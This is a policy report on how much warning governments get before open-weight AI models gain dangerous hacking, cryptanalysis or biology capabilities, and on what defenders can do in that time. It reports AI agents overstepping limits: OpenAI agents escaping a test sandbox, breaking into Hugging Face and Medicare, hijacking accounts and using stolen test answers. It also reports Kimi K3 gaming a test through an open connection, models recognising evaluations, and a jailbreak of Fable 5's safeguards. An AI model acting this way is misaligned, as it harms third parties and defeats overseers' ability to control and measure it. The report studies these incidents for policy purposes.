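When Z.AI published GLM-5.3's weights at the end of August, the big software makers had used the head start well, but many open-source projects hadn't caught up. This hasn't yet led to a known wave of attacks on the flaws Mythos found. VulnCheck knew of attacks on only two of the 442 catalogued flaws whose discovery it attributes to Anthropic. That is mildly reassuring, though it is little evidence about unpublished flaws.

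### When a fix helps attackers

A published fix can show attackers where the flaw was, but using that information to build an attack used to take skill and time. In 2020 the security company Mandiant found that attackers took a month or longer to exploit 16 of 25 such flaws, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic study shows AI needs hours, not weeks, to build exploits*. In Anthropic's tests this year, Mythos Preview had a working attack on Firefox's code within an hour of a fix becoming public, 18 days before Mozilla shipped the repaired browser.

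Few people could use Mythos Preview, but anyone can download GLM-5.3, which Ament and colleagues used to build their $1,000 attacks on six Firefox releases. They allowed up to 48 hours for each release, and the fastest attempt took 12. The victim only had to load a web page for the attacker to read files on the victim's computer.

The Firefox experiment cost over $100,000, including setup. Similar spending on attacks against Chrome produced nothing, although the researchers don't take this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe from better prompts or stronger models.

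A defender's job therefore continues after a patch is published. Firefox now updates every week, so an attacker who needs two days to prepare an attack might have several more to use it. If a hospital takes three months to install an update, the attacker has most of those three months. Companies can be this slow because staff have to file tickets, patch systems one by one and make sure a change doesn't disrupt the business (Fortune, 2026).

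Ament and colleagues suggest that software makers keep fixes private until they are ready to deliver them. That would help Firefox users more than the hospital, because attackers can also study a finished update. Mythos Preview did this with Windows updates, even though Microsoft doesn't publish the Windows source code.

### Replacing encryption

Replacements for vulnerable encryption already exist, so nearly all the time needed is for installing them. In December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithm and withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

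Before then, on 2 December, the NSA had urged the agencies that run national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers and relies on mathematics without these weaknesses. Officials said the discoveries posed no immediate and widespread threat.

This is an encouraging example of notice, because the companies reported early and officials turned the report into advice that others could follow. But following the advice takes a long time. OpenAI and Anthropic moved the deadline for switching their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems due earlier. Even two wealthy technology companies that know exactly what is wrong may need almost seven months.

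Britain's timetable is much longer. *Cyber chiefs unveil new roadmap for post-quantum cryptography migration*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) issued in March 2025, gives organisations until 2028 to find what needs replacing, until 2031 to upgrade the most important systems and until 2035 to finish. After the December warning, NCSC urged organisations to keep to these dates but didn't bring them forward. If an open-weight model found the same weaknesses in August 2027, even the most important upgrades might not be finished for more than three years.

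Nobody has measured how far open-weight models lag in this kind of mathematics, so August 2027 is only an illustrative date. The weaknesses may also be hard to exploit in practice.

About 70% of British internet traffic already has post-quantum protection, according to Smout, in *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat*. The NCSC expects many small businesses to get the new encryption through routine upgrades from their suppliers, while some large organisations need years of planning and investment. In July the cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought there could hardly be a better time for AI to get good at breaking encryption, because the move to new methods was under way. Preparing for quantum computers had given defenders a head start that the AI companies' notice alone couldn't have provided.

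Data that attackers have already copied is a harder problem. The NSA warns that adversaries are collecting encrypted information to read once they can break the encryption, and no later upgrade protects those copies. The mathematician Michele Mosca's rule of thumb is that the data's owner is already late if the years the data must stay secret plus the years needed to switch encryption exceed the years until attackers can break the old encryption. Suppose a hospital's records must stay secret for 20 years and it switches in four. If attackers can break the old encryption in ten years, they will be able to read records they copied before the switch.

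The new encryption could also have weaknesses. Days before the NSA's advisory, Anthropic described a method quantum computers could use against post-quantum encryption, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. The threat is hypothetical for now, and the companies say it is unrelated to the weaknesses they reported to the government. But if researchers had to replace the new standards too, many organisations would have to start again.

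### Screening, tests and vaccines

A warning about biology tends to be less specific than one about software. Browser makers can run a model that breaks into browsers and see which flaws it finds. But when a model can help people make pathogens, scientists can't start on a matching vaccine, because nobody knows which pathogen an attacker will choose.

COVID shows how long it can take to build a defence after a threat is identified. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome on 11 January 2020, and Britain authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on 2 December, almost 11 months later. Most people then waited months more for a dose. Researchers had designed the leading vaccines within weeks, so trials and manufacturing took most of the time. Using AI to design vaccines faster would therefore save little time.

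Flu vaccines can be quicker because manufacturers mainly have to change the strain. American scientists identified a new pandemic flu in April 2009, and the first people got the vaccine in early October. The autumn wave of infections peaked that month, before most people could get a dose.

The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international vaccine fund, wants to shorten vaccine development so that a vaccine is ready for authorisation within 100 days of scientists identifying a new pathogen. Meeting that target would require somebody to build factories and develop vaccines for related viruses before the pathogen is identified. A capability notice could help persuade a government to pay for that work, but the work would take years.

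Tests for a known pathogen are faster to develop. German scientists had a test for COVID within days of the genome's publication. But in the United States, many state laboratories received faulty kits in early February 2020 and couldn't test widely until the end of the month. Detecting an unknown pathogen is harder, because laboratories have to sequence everything in a sample and look for something unusual. Few places do this routinely, and a national system would probably take years to build.

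Screening DNA orders is the most promising use of a short window. Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues at Microsoft and elsewhere reported in *Science* in October 2025 that AI could redesign dangerous proteins so that suppliers' screening software sometimes missed them. Software makers updated their tools, which then caught about 97% of the versions most likely to still work. The whole process, which began in 2023, took about two years. Now that the researchers know how to do this, they could probably respond to a similar problem much faster.

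Getting every DNA supplier to screen its orders is a political task. In May 2025 President Trump told officials to revise the federal rules on screening within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. Gaps in screening also matter more than gaps in software patching, because a hospital that patches a flaw is safer even if others don't, while an attacker can buy DNA from any supplier that doesn't screen.

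### Which jobs fit the window

The table applies the five-month and eight-month windows to some of these jobs. The software rows allow a month for assessment and two weeks to write a patch. Browser users then take about two weeks to update, but the plant can install updates only during its yearly shutdown.

| Job | Time needed (months) | Slack with a lag of 4 months | Slack with a lag of 7 months |
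|---|---|---|---|
| Patch a browser and update most users | 2 | +3 | +6 |
| Patch equipment in a plant that shuts down once a year | Up to 13.5 | Down to −8.5 | Down to −5.5 |
| Replace encryption at OpenAI and Anthropic | About 7 | −2 | +1 |
| Replace encryption in Britain's most important systems | About 49 | −44 | −41 |
| Develop a new vaccine as fast as for COVID | About 11 | −6 | −3 |

The vaccine row is optimistic because it counts time from the notice, as if scientists already knew the pathogen. If an open-weight model were the first to reach the dangerous capability, with no warning, every job in the table would be late by the full time it takes.

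A few months' warning helps most when one organisation can make a fix and deliver it to everyone, as a browser maker can. It helps much less when thousands of owners have to install the fix themselves, even if someone writes it quickly. Even when a handful of companies control production, as with vaccines, they still need time to test the product on people.

In August, more than 100 companies warned of "a limited window" to strengthen defences, with hospitals and water treatment plants among the likely targets, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Many hospitals and water plants run old equipment and have few security staff, so they are less able than a browser maker to strengthen their defences in the months they have.

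When a defence takes a long time to put in place, a warning is mainly useful as a reason to start, or to take a weaker measure in the meantime. The NSA advises agencies to isolate and monitor any system whose encryption they can't replace immediately. A water company can disconnect a vulnerable control system from the internet in days, even if replacing it will take years. Such measures can be inconvenient, but almost any warning leaves enough time for them.

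### Whether notice can leak

Anyone who hears a warning might pass it on, and AI has made even a vague leak dangerous. In October 2026, researchers using GPT-5.6 Sol found critical flaws in PHP, a language that runs many websites, and planned to keep the flaws secret until a patch was ready. One of the researchers told Dan Lorenc, who runs the software security company Chainguard, that something was coming in PHP. *The Hackening* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that his company found one of the flaws that same night. The secrecy broke down more than six hours before the planned release.

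A few weeks earlier, another programmer had used AI agents to find a flaw, knowing only roughly what it was about. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, concludes that a rumour of a flaw is enough for an AI agent to find it.

The time budget gives a rough test of whether notice is worth this risk. Notice adds time at the start of the window, but a leak can take time off the end by helping others catch up sooner. If a company gives 30 days' notice and a leak speeds up a rival by ten days, defenders still gain 20 days. If the leak speeds up the rival by 40 days, defenders lose ten days.

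News that a model is good at hacking would rarely save a rival much time, since the rival still has to train one. But if a report names a particular flaw, an attacker might use an available model to find it within hours, long before most owners can patch their systems. Officials can therefore share a general warning widely, but should give details of unpatched flaws only to the people who will fix them.

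The encryption weaknesses fall in between, because a rival with a strong mathematical model could skip a lot of searching if it had a hint about which algorithm is weak. Even the companies that officials briefed said little. Cloudflare's chief executive confirmed that his company knew of "a big deal" but couldn't give all the details, according to Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount*. Thieves could still steal the findings from the AI companies, which say they have restricted access and tightened security.

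Secrecy hinders defenders less in this case than it would with most software flaws. A bank can move to the new standards without knowing what is wrong with the old ones, although it can't tell which of its systems to move first. A hospital can likewise stockpile masks or disconnect old equipment without knowing the specific threat. When a defence works against many threats, officials can tell people what to do without telling them exactly why.

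## Whether developers report and governments act

The time budget assumes that a developer reports a dangerous ability promptly and that officials then use the report well. Companies have published few capability notices, so much of the evidence on their reporting habits comes from incidents. The best evidence on how governments respond comes from four weeks in June and July 2026, when US officials restricted two companies' models.

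### Why a developer might not report

A developer can't report an ability that its tests miss. In June 2026 OpenAI concluded that its new model GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach the Critical threshold for cyberattack. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found flaws and some of the building blocks of an attack but never built a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) concedes that "benchmark thresholds cannot capture every way a model may be used".

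About two weeks later, an agent running on Sol and a stronger unreleased model escaped from OpenAI's test environment through a previously unknown flaw, then broke into Hugging Face. Sol's rating may still have been correct, since the stronger model may have done the hardest parts. But an official who had read only the June result would not have expected the escape or the break-in.

When a reporting threshold is vague, a developer can honestly decide that it has nothing to report. After its dispute with the government in June, Anthropic promised officials early access to models that "materially advance the capability frontier" in areas relevant to national security, but Anthropic decides what counts as material. A model that only matched a rival's might not qualify, although officials would learn from it that the ability was spreading.

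Companies may also fear the consequences of reporting. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, an analysis for the Institute for Law & AI, point out that companies that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than those that don't. Like Kolt and colleagues, they worry that a duty to report could lead companies to test less. They propose setting minimum standards for risk assessments and letting companies combine and anonymise some reports, so that companies don't suffer for testing thoroughly.

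### Two break-ins by OpenAI's agents

In 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face and of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. OpenAI's disclosures were incident reports, not capability notices, but they are still useful evidence of how quickly a company notices a problem and whom it tells.

| Event | Hugging Face | Medicare |
|---|---|---|
| Agent breaks in | 11 July | 19 June |
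| OpenAI finds out | About 18–19 July | By 12 August |
| OpenAI contacts the victim | About 20 July | 10 September |
| Public hears of the break-in | 16 July | 24 September |
| Public hears that OpenAI's agent did it | 21 July | 24 September |

OpenAI had switched off the agent's usual filters for the hacking test that led to the first break-in. According to The Straits Times' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, OpenAI realised what had happened only after Hugging Face publicly described the attack. Staff then found the evidence in OpenAI's logs. By the time OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, Hugging Face had called the FBI. People familiar with OpenAI's methods said it often runs several tests at once, which produce more data than employees can easily follow. OpenAI said the account contained several inaccuracies but didn't identify them.

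Outside researchers later found that as early as May, OpenAI's agents had hijacked Hugging Face users' accounts and probed the site for weaknesses, according to CNA's *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* (2026).

OpenAI may have had no legal duty to report the July break-in. California, New York and Illinois define a reportable "critical safety incident" in identical terms, with four categories. Three of them require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer, and Arnold and Llerena go through its conditions one by one:

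1. **The model used deception to get round its developer's controls.** The agent bypassed its restrictions and tried to pass the test with stolen answers, but it may not have hidden anything.
2. **This happened outside a test designed to provoke it.** The condition is arguably met, since OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking skill and not to provoke an attack on a real company.
3. **The behaviour showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.** This is the hardest condition to meet, because the attack injured nobody and did limited financial damage.

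The duty arguably doesn't apply, because all three conditions have to hold. A company might also need a long investigation to find out whether they do, although a report is meant to help officials start one. When the duty does apply, the company has to give little more than the date and a short summary.

Arnold and Llerena would base the duty to report incidents on how much the information would change officials' understanding of the risks. A developer would then have to report unexpected hacking ability in an unreleased model even if it had harmed no one, so some incident reports would be nearly as useful as capability notices.

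### How the Medicare report reached the government

The Medicare agent was researching public medical spending in an internal test. It failed to get non-public data from one health agency, then hacked into a statistics portal belonging to another, Services Australia. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on documents that a minister tabled in parliament.

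OpenAI's security team had recorded the break-in by 12 August, after reviewing billions of test and training runs. On 10 September, 29 days later, OpenAI emailed Services Australia's inbox for public tips. Staff saw the message almost 36 hours later and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email arrived.

OpenAI attributed its delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the way OpenAI had notified the government unacceptable. The government's own systems had missed the break-in, and *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reported that Albanese said the investigation would cover that failure too.

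The news took at least 38 days to get from OpenAI's internal record to the prime minister's office. A capability notice that took that long would exceed the 30 days that the June order allows for government access.

Companies probably report capabilities faster than accidents. A developer finds capabilities through tests it chooses to run, so it doesn't have to search billions of records. A powerful model also helps sell the company's services, while a break-in can lead to lawsuits. OpenAI publicly warned in August that Astra might have Critical hacking abilities, but Australia didn't learn of the Medicare incident until September. OpenAI and Anthropic told the US government about the encryption weaknesses before telling the public.

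However, the nine-day delay inside the Australian government would be just as likely with a capability notice. A named office with staff on duty would prevent most of that delay at low cost.

In October, OpenAI and Anthropic told Australia's parliament that they would welcome a duty to report break-ins by their agents, and acknowledged that reporting was currently voluntary, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. The government plans to introduce such a law in 2027. A new regulator could penalise companies that don't report "rapidly", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. A less reliable account, HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, adds that companies that report on time should get some protection from penalties.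 That would make companies less afraid to report, but the duty Albanese described covers misbehaviour and cyber incidents, not newly discovered abilities.

### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US government has reacted much faster than Australia's did, though not always in ways that encourage reporting. On 9 June 2026, a week after President Trump signed the June order, Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive work. The US government and AISI had both helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch.

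Researchers at Amazon then found a way past the safeguards. They got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. After the government learned of their report, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a directive on 12 June barring any foreign national from using either model, including people in the United States and Anthropic's foreign staff. Anthropic couldn't check each user's nationality, so it switched off both models worldwide.

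The government's public reason was national security, as officials feared that hostile actors would bypass the safeguards. A senior official also blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the government's concerns, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Officials had reportedly told the company that this release would be the first test of the June order, and they thought it hadn't taken their request for a fix seriously enough. A source close to Anthropic said officials had simply asked it to withdraw Fable within 90 minutes, without giving details, and that it had never refused to fix anything. Both accounts come from unnamed people with a stake in the dispute, so outsiders can't tell who is right.

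Fox Business reported that the bypass opened up the full hacking abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) disputes this. In the company's tests, weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model it tried, including its own much older Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. According to Cybersecurity Dive, a coalition of leading cybersecurity experts also argued that less powerful models had the same problem. If Anthropic and the experts are right, the directive denied attackers very little, because they could have used another model.

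Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases. It objected that this decision didn't follow a clear and fair process, set out in law and based on technical facts. It also warned that no company can prevent every bypass, so the same standard would halt nearly all new releases.

The restrictions ended in stages. Commerce secretary Howard Lutnick wrote on 26 June that Anthropic could release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to Fortune (2026). More than 100 American companies and federal agencies got access. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day with a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocked harmless requests from programmers more often. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) called the result "an ad hoc regulatory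 environment".

### The limited release of GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI's experience the same month is closer to a capability notice followed by government action. Before launching GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI showed officials its plans and what the model could do. The officials asked it to start with a small group of partners, which it did on 26 June. The government approved each customer's access, and no American company had launched a leading model this way before, according to The Next Web (2026). Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI opened Sol to the public on 9 July, after the administration agreed.

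OpenAI went along with this as a short-term step but said it shouldn't become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from users who need them, including cyber defenders.

A limited release helps defenders only if they have access and use the time to fix their systems. OpenAI intended this one partly to test whether Sol's safeguards could stop misuse without blocking normal work, and that test does not prepare defenders for an open-weight model.

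### What the next developer might conclude

A developer deciding whether to approach officials could compare these two cases. OpenAI told officials about its model and waited 13 days for a full release. Anthropic's public model was offline for 19 days after officials heard about a problem from someone else. If a day of delay hurts the developer as much as a day of shutdown, staying silent is better for the developer unless it sees at least a 68% chance that officials will find out anyway (13 ÷ 19). If a day of shutdown hurts three times as much, because customers already depend on the model, that threshold falls to about 23%.

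The comparison is crude, partly because Anthropic hadn't kept quiet. It had worked with officials for weeks before the launch, and they acted against it anyway. Another developer could reasonably conclude that cooperation offers little protection.

Anthropic responded by promising to give officials earlier access to its most advanced models, tell them about serious bypasses, show them its intelligence on misuse before publishing it, and provide computing power for government tests. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, suggests that Anthropic did this because it was preparing to sell shares and investors would worry about a government that could switch off its models at will.

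Threats can make a company share more, at least when it has a lot to lose in the United States. But it may share only what officials are likely to discover anyway. Predictable rules would help, because a developer could work out in advance what would happen if it notified the government. In early July the government was negotiating voluntary standards that would set benchmarks and timelines for releases and clarify who gets access, according to *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026). But developers outside the process can't predict the consequences of a notice while the White House's August framework stays unpublished.

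Neither intervention gave a foreign open-weight developer any reason to report. Officials had leverage over Anthropic and OpenAI because both companies host their models and depend on American customers.

### Who in the government can judge a notice

CAISI is the natural office to assess a notice about anything other than hacking. Developers often give it versions of their models with weaker safeguards, so that its staff can test whether the models help with biological weapons or automated cyberattacks, or behave in ways that would be hard to control. But its agreements with five companies have no statutory basis, and any company can withdraw at any time. The Next Web notes that CAISI can't demand information or block a release.

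CAISI is also short of money. IFP, a think tank, puts CAISI's operating budget at $15 million. Representative Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to establish CAISI in law, thinks the center needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* estimates that receiving notices alone would be cheap, so most of the extra money would have to go toward checking the claims in them.

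CAISI's political position is weak too. The White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days, reportedly because he had worked at Anthropic. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that CAISI was only peripherally involved in the decisions on Fable, Mythos and GPT-5.6, and attributes the decision to block Anthropic's models to a struggle among people with influence over the president. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards on Fable, which the government shut down, and found both extraordinarily strong.

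The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* recommends that Congress give CAISI more money and a legal mandate that would protect it from political turnover. These changes would also make CAISI a more credible recipient of notices, because developers could expect specialists to read their reports before anyone decided to act on them.

The June order gives the NSA a clearer role, but only on hacking, and gives no office an equivalent role on biology. The law firm Ropes & Gray says foreign developers may hesitate to hand their models to an American spy agency, and that doing so could raise security concerns in their home countries.

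A report can also fail to reach the agencies that could respond to it. Arnold and Llerena write that some state laws restrict what a state may do with companies' assessments of the models they use internally. An official in Illinois might learn that an unreleased model had a dangerous new ability and be unable to tell federal agencies.

### Auditors, embedded evaluators and whistleblowers

People outside a company's management can make up for some of these failures. An auditor can check whether the company ran suitable tests and interpreted them honestly, which helps when the company has missed an ability or played it down. OpenAI (2026) says that after the Hugging Face break-in, it asked the security company CrowdStrike to help check its understanding of what the models had done, and asked METR and Redwood Research to assess the models' behaviour. These reviewers came in after the damage,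 and for a capability notice to arrive early, an auditor would have to examine the model during development.

An embedded evaluator works inside the company for months at a time, with much of an employee's access. The evaluator might see a worrying test result the day it appears, while an annual auditor would see it much later. But what the government hears depends on the evaluator's contract. If the company can delay or edit the evaluator's reports, officials may learn of the result no sooner than they would have from the company. Embedded evaluators would be much more useful for warning governments if their contracts let them report directly to a named official when a model crosses a threshold.

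Whistleblower protection is for cases where a company knows about a danger and keeps it secret. California's SB 53 protects employees who work on the most serious safety risks if they tell the state attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger to the public. Even with protection, employees who report a danger risk their careers, and they can reveal only what someone in the company has already noticed.

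All three depend on the developer's cooperation or on a law that covers its staff. A company in Beijing that publishes weights can refuse to admit auditors or evaluators, and California can't protect the company's employees from dismissal. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 came only after Z.AI had released the model.

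## What can be done about models no one gives notice of

When a developer publishes weights without telling any government, officials can still download the model and test it. They can also try to slow the developers who are catching up, persuade them to release models more cautiously, or make published models harder to use. Only some of these measures lengthen the warning window. Others shorten the time defenders need, or just help officials learn sooner that the danger has arrived.

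### Testing models after release

Nobody needs permission to test a model that anyone can download. AISI tests the open-weight models most likely to lead at hacking when they come out, and it published its results for GLM-5.2 a month after Z.AI released the weights. AISI and CAISI published their test of Kimi K3 four days before its weights came out on 27 July, according to Sharma (2026) in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*.

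CAISI produced its overall hacking score for K3 quickly, using a single benchmark of 41 tasks, so the margin of error is wider than for other models.

If a model's weights are already public, a test can only help defenders start sooner, not lengthen the warning window. In the time budget, a defensive job took six months, including a month to assess the danger. If a permanent team could do the assessment in a week, defenders would finish about three weeks earlier, but still more than five months after attackers could download the model.

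At advertised prices, ten full attempts at AISI's simulated network attack with GLM-5.2 would cost about $460 in computing. Most of the expense of testing is skilled staff, and CAISI doesn't have many.

A thorough test takes longer, because Tse and colleagues recommend that testers first retrain the weights on harmful material, as an attacker might.

A model can also cheat on a test. The security company Frontier Security tested K3 in an isolated environment that blocked incoming connections but mistakenly allowed outgoing ones. K3 detected the open connection, found the test's reference solutions on GitHub and used them, according to Business Standard's *Kimi K3 Sandbox Escape Reignites Open AI Models Debate*. If nobody had checked, K3 would have seemed more capable than it was. A model could also seem less capable than it is, since Tse and colleagues warn that advanced models increasingly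 recognise when someone is testing them.

Some people may not trust a government's results about a foreign rival. When CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind and reported that the gap was widening, The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* pointed out that an independent index showed a fairly steady gap and that CAISI probably had a political agenda. Some of CAISI's tests were private, so outsiders can't repeat them, but developers can't train for them either. Joint tests with another country, as with K3, should make the results more credible.

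### Chips and cloud computing

Export controls can do very little about weights that are already public. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that would have controlled exports of the most powerful closed models' weights, but it left out open-weight models, and the Trump administration dropped it that May. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can still work, "but only at the right chokepoints". The most obvious one is the supply of chips, which a developer needs to train a model before it can publish the weights.

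The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. The House Select Committee on China argues in a report that Chinese companies still can't make leading AI chips in the quantity or quality they need, so they have weaker models and depend on foreign cloud computing. The committee also complains that gaps in American policy and enforcement waste this advantage.

American policy has been inconsistent. In January 2026 the government reopened a way for Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China, while Congress considered limits on renting advanced chips remotely, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026). By July some H200s had shipped, with a 25% surcharge. A Commerce Department official called the quantity trivial, and Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remained banned, Hindustan Times reported.

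A Chinese company can also use chips that never enter China. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of using export-controlled Nvidia servers in Thailand, according to the International Center for Law & Economics. Business Standard reported that Moonshot had not responded. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress, would extend export controls to cloud services. This could close the route if cloud companies checked who their customers really were. The American Conservative's *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up* objects that blocking legitimate foreign customers would send them to America's competitors.

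Barnett cites a range of 3- to 60-fold for yearly improvements in algorithms, which gives a rough idea of how long chip controls could delay a developer. If controls halved the computing a developer could put into its best model, better algorithms would make up for the loss in about seven and a half months at the slower rate and about two months at the faster rate. Even a two-month delay would turn the time budget's one-month shortfall into a one-month surplus. But this assumes that the developer can't get computing elsewhere and that nothing else holds it back.

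Z.AI says it trained GLM-5.2 entirely on Huawei chips, so a ban on Nvidia chips would not have prevented that model. Z.AI might have released it sooner, or made it stronger, if it could have bought any chips it wanted. Just Security argues that export controls can't decide who leads in AI but may gain time. That would be enough for preparing defences.

Controls on American models, such as the June directive against Anthropic, can backfire by pushing customers towards open-weight models. Lawfare reports that the directive damaged trust among users around the world, and that even Palantir, an American defence contractor, urged customers to use open-weight models to "control their fate". More customers could bring in more money to develop new open-weight models.

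### Distillation

To distil a closed model, a developer sends it huge numbers of questions, often through many accounts. Anthropic has accused Moonshot, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Alibaba's Qwen team of doing this to Claude on a large scale. Kratsios accused Moonshot of using a platform designed to avoid detection.

How much this helped Moonshot is disputed. Semafor's *It’s time to learn to live with open-source AI* reports that some experts doubted the White House's claim that K3 was a distilled version of Anthropic's Fable. Zvi Mowshowitz concludes in *On Kimi K3* that distillation from Claude was clearly part of the explanation but nowhere near all of it. He attributes many of K3's gains to its size of 2.8 trillion parameters.

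Distillation may also transfer some skills better than others. K3 was much weaker at exploiting software flaws than at general tasks, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation may be the reason. This may be because a closed model that blocks hacking requests gives anyone copying it few good examples to learn from. If so, safeguards on a closed model can slightly delay the open-weight models that follow it.

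Closed developers can look for suspicious accounts and ban them. The government can impose sanctions or trade blacklisting on companies that benefit, as Bessent threatened after K3 came out. A penalty can't bring back weights a company has already published, but it might discourage the company from doing the same again.

Amodei thinks distillation can bring Chinese developers within a few months of the leaders but can't take them past. This implies the lag would be longer without distillation, though nobody has measured by how much. Trying to prevent it would also burden ordinary customers, who would face more identity checks. The companies that signed the July letter for open weights also defend distillation as a standard technique and want governments to act only against direct misappropriation.

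### China's own export rules

China's government may be able to limit Chinese open-weight models more effectively than the US government can. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, reported in July that Beijing was considering restricting exports of these models. In October, Beijing published a draft that covers advanced large models as well as hacking tools.

According to Shivam's *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, the draft's criteria include training with at least 10²⁶ operations, having at least two trillion parameters and ranking among the world's top ten models. K3 has well over two trillion parameters. Foreign customers could still use Chinese models through websites and other hosted services, so the rules could in effect turn the largest open-weight models into closed ones for the rest of the world.

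That could lengthen the warning window more than anything the United States has tried. But the draft isn't final, and the public consultation ran until 15 November. A developer might also stay just under two trillion parameters or get a licence from Beijing. If a company could still publish weights inside China, somebody would probably copy them abroad. Foreign defenders would also lose access to such models, including companies like Hugging Face, which used a Chinese model after a break-in.

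### Removing dangerous material from training data

A developer that wants to publish its weights can try to make sure that the model never learns the most dangerous skills. This is harder to undo than a trained refusal. The best-known experiment is *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues at EleutherAI, AISI and elsewhere. It tested whether filtering could keep knowledge about biological weapons out of a model:

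1. A list of suspicious terms picked out documents that might be dangerous, and a small AI model then decided which ones to remove. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training.
2. The researchers trained several models from scratch, some on the filtered data and some on the full data. Each had 6.9 billion parameters.
3. They tested the models on knowledge relevant to biological threats and on unrelated subjects.
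4. They then attacked the filtered models by training them on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, in up to 10,000 steps.

The filtered models knew much less about biological threats and did as well as the others on unrelated subjects. They also resisted the attack more than ten times better than models given safeguards after training. "Unlearning", which tries to erase knowledge from a finished model, is far weaker. Fewer than 100 training examples can reverse it, according to an update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025).

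An attacker could still supply the missing information in a prompt or through a search tool. The models were also very small. K3 has about 400 times as many parameters, and a much larger model might work out some of the missing knowledge from ordinary biology. Bengio and colleagues add that developers can't easily be sure they have found every dangerous document in such large datasets.

Hacking is harder to filter out, because a model that writes good software has learned much of what an attacker needs. According to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*, Moonshot removed hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's mid-training data but kept general coding. It did the same with the tasks it used for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and gets rewards for success.

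These precautions cut the model's score on Moonshot's hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, doubling its failure rate. But its predecessor had scored only 33%, according to The Next Web, so the precautions removed only about a sixth of the improvement. Moonshot made that improvement in roughly three months, so filtering may have set the model's hacking ability back by only a few weeks.

So filtering looks more promising for biology than for hacking. It could lengthen the warning window considerably if a dangerous skill depends on rare knowledge that developers can leave out. Filtering takes little computing, but it makes the model less useful to some legitimate users, such as vaccine researchers or companies looking for flaws in their own software. It works only if every leading open-weight developer does it, since an attacker needs just one model with the knowledge.

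### Staged release

A developer can also give defenders the model first and publish the weights later, as Z.AI did when it held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks. Moonshot published K3's weights 11 days after launching the model, and K3.1 Pro's about 12 days after launch.

Each day of delay adds a day to the warning window, as long as nobody else publishes an equal model in the meantime. Two weeks might be enough for a browser maker to fix some flaws, but not for most hospitals to install the updates. Who gets access also matters. A Chinese security company that tests the model can help an American water plant only if it finds a flaw in the plant's equipment and tells the manufacturer.

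A delay of three months would help far more, but it could badly hurt the developer's business. If Z.AI had held back GLM-5.2's weights from mid-June until mid-September, few people would have wanted the model, because by then they could already download K3 and GLM-5.3, which were both better at hacking. An open-weight developer has little reason to wait that long unless its competitors do too.

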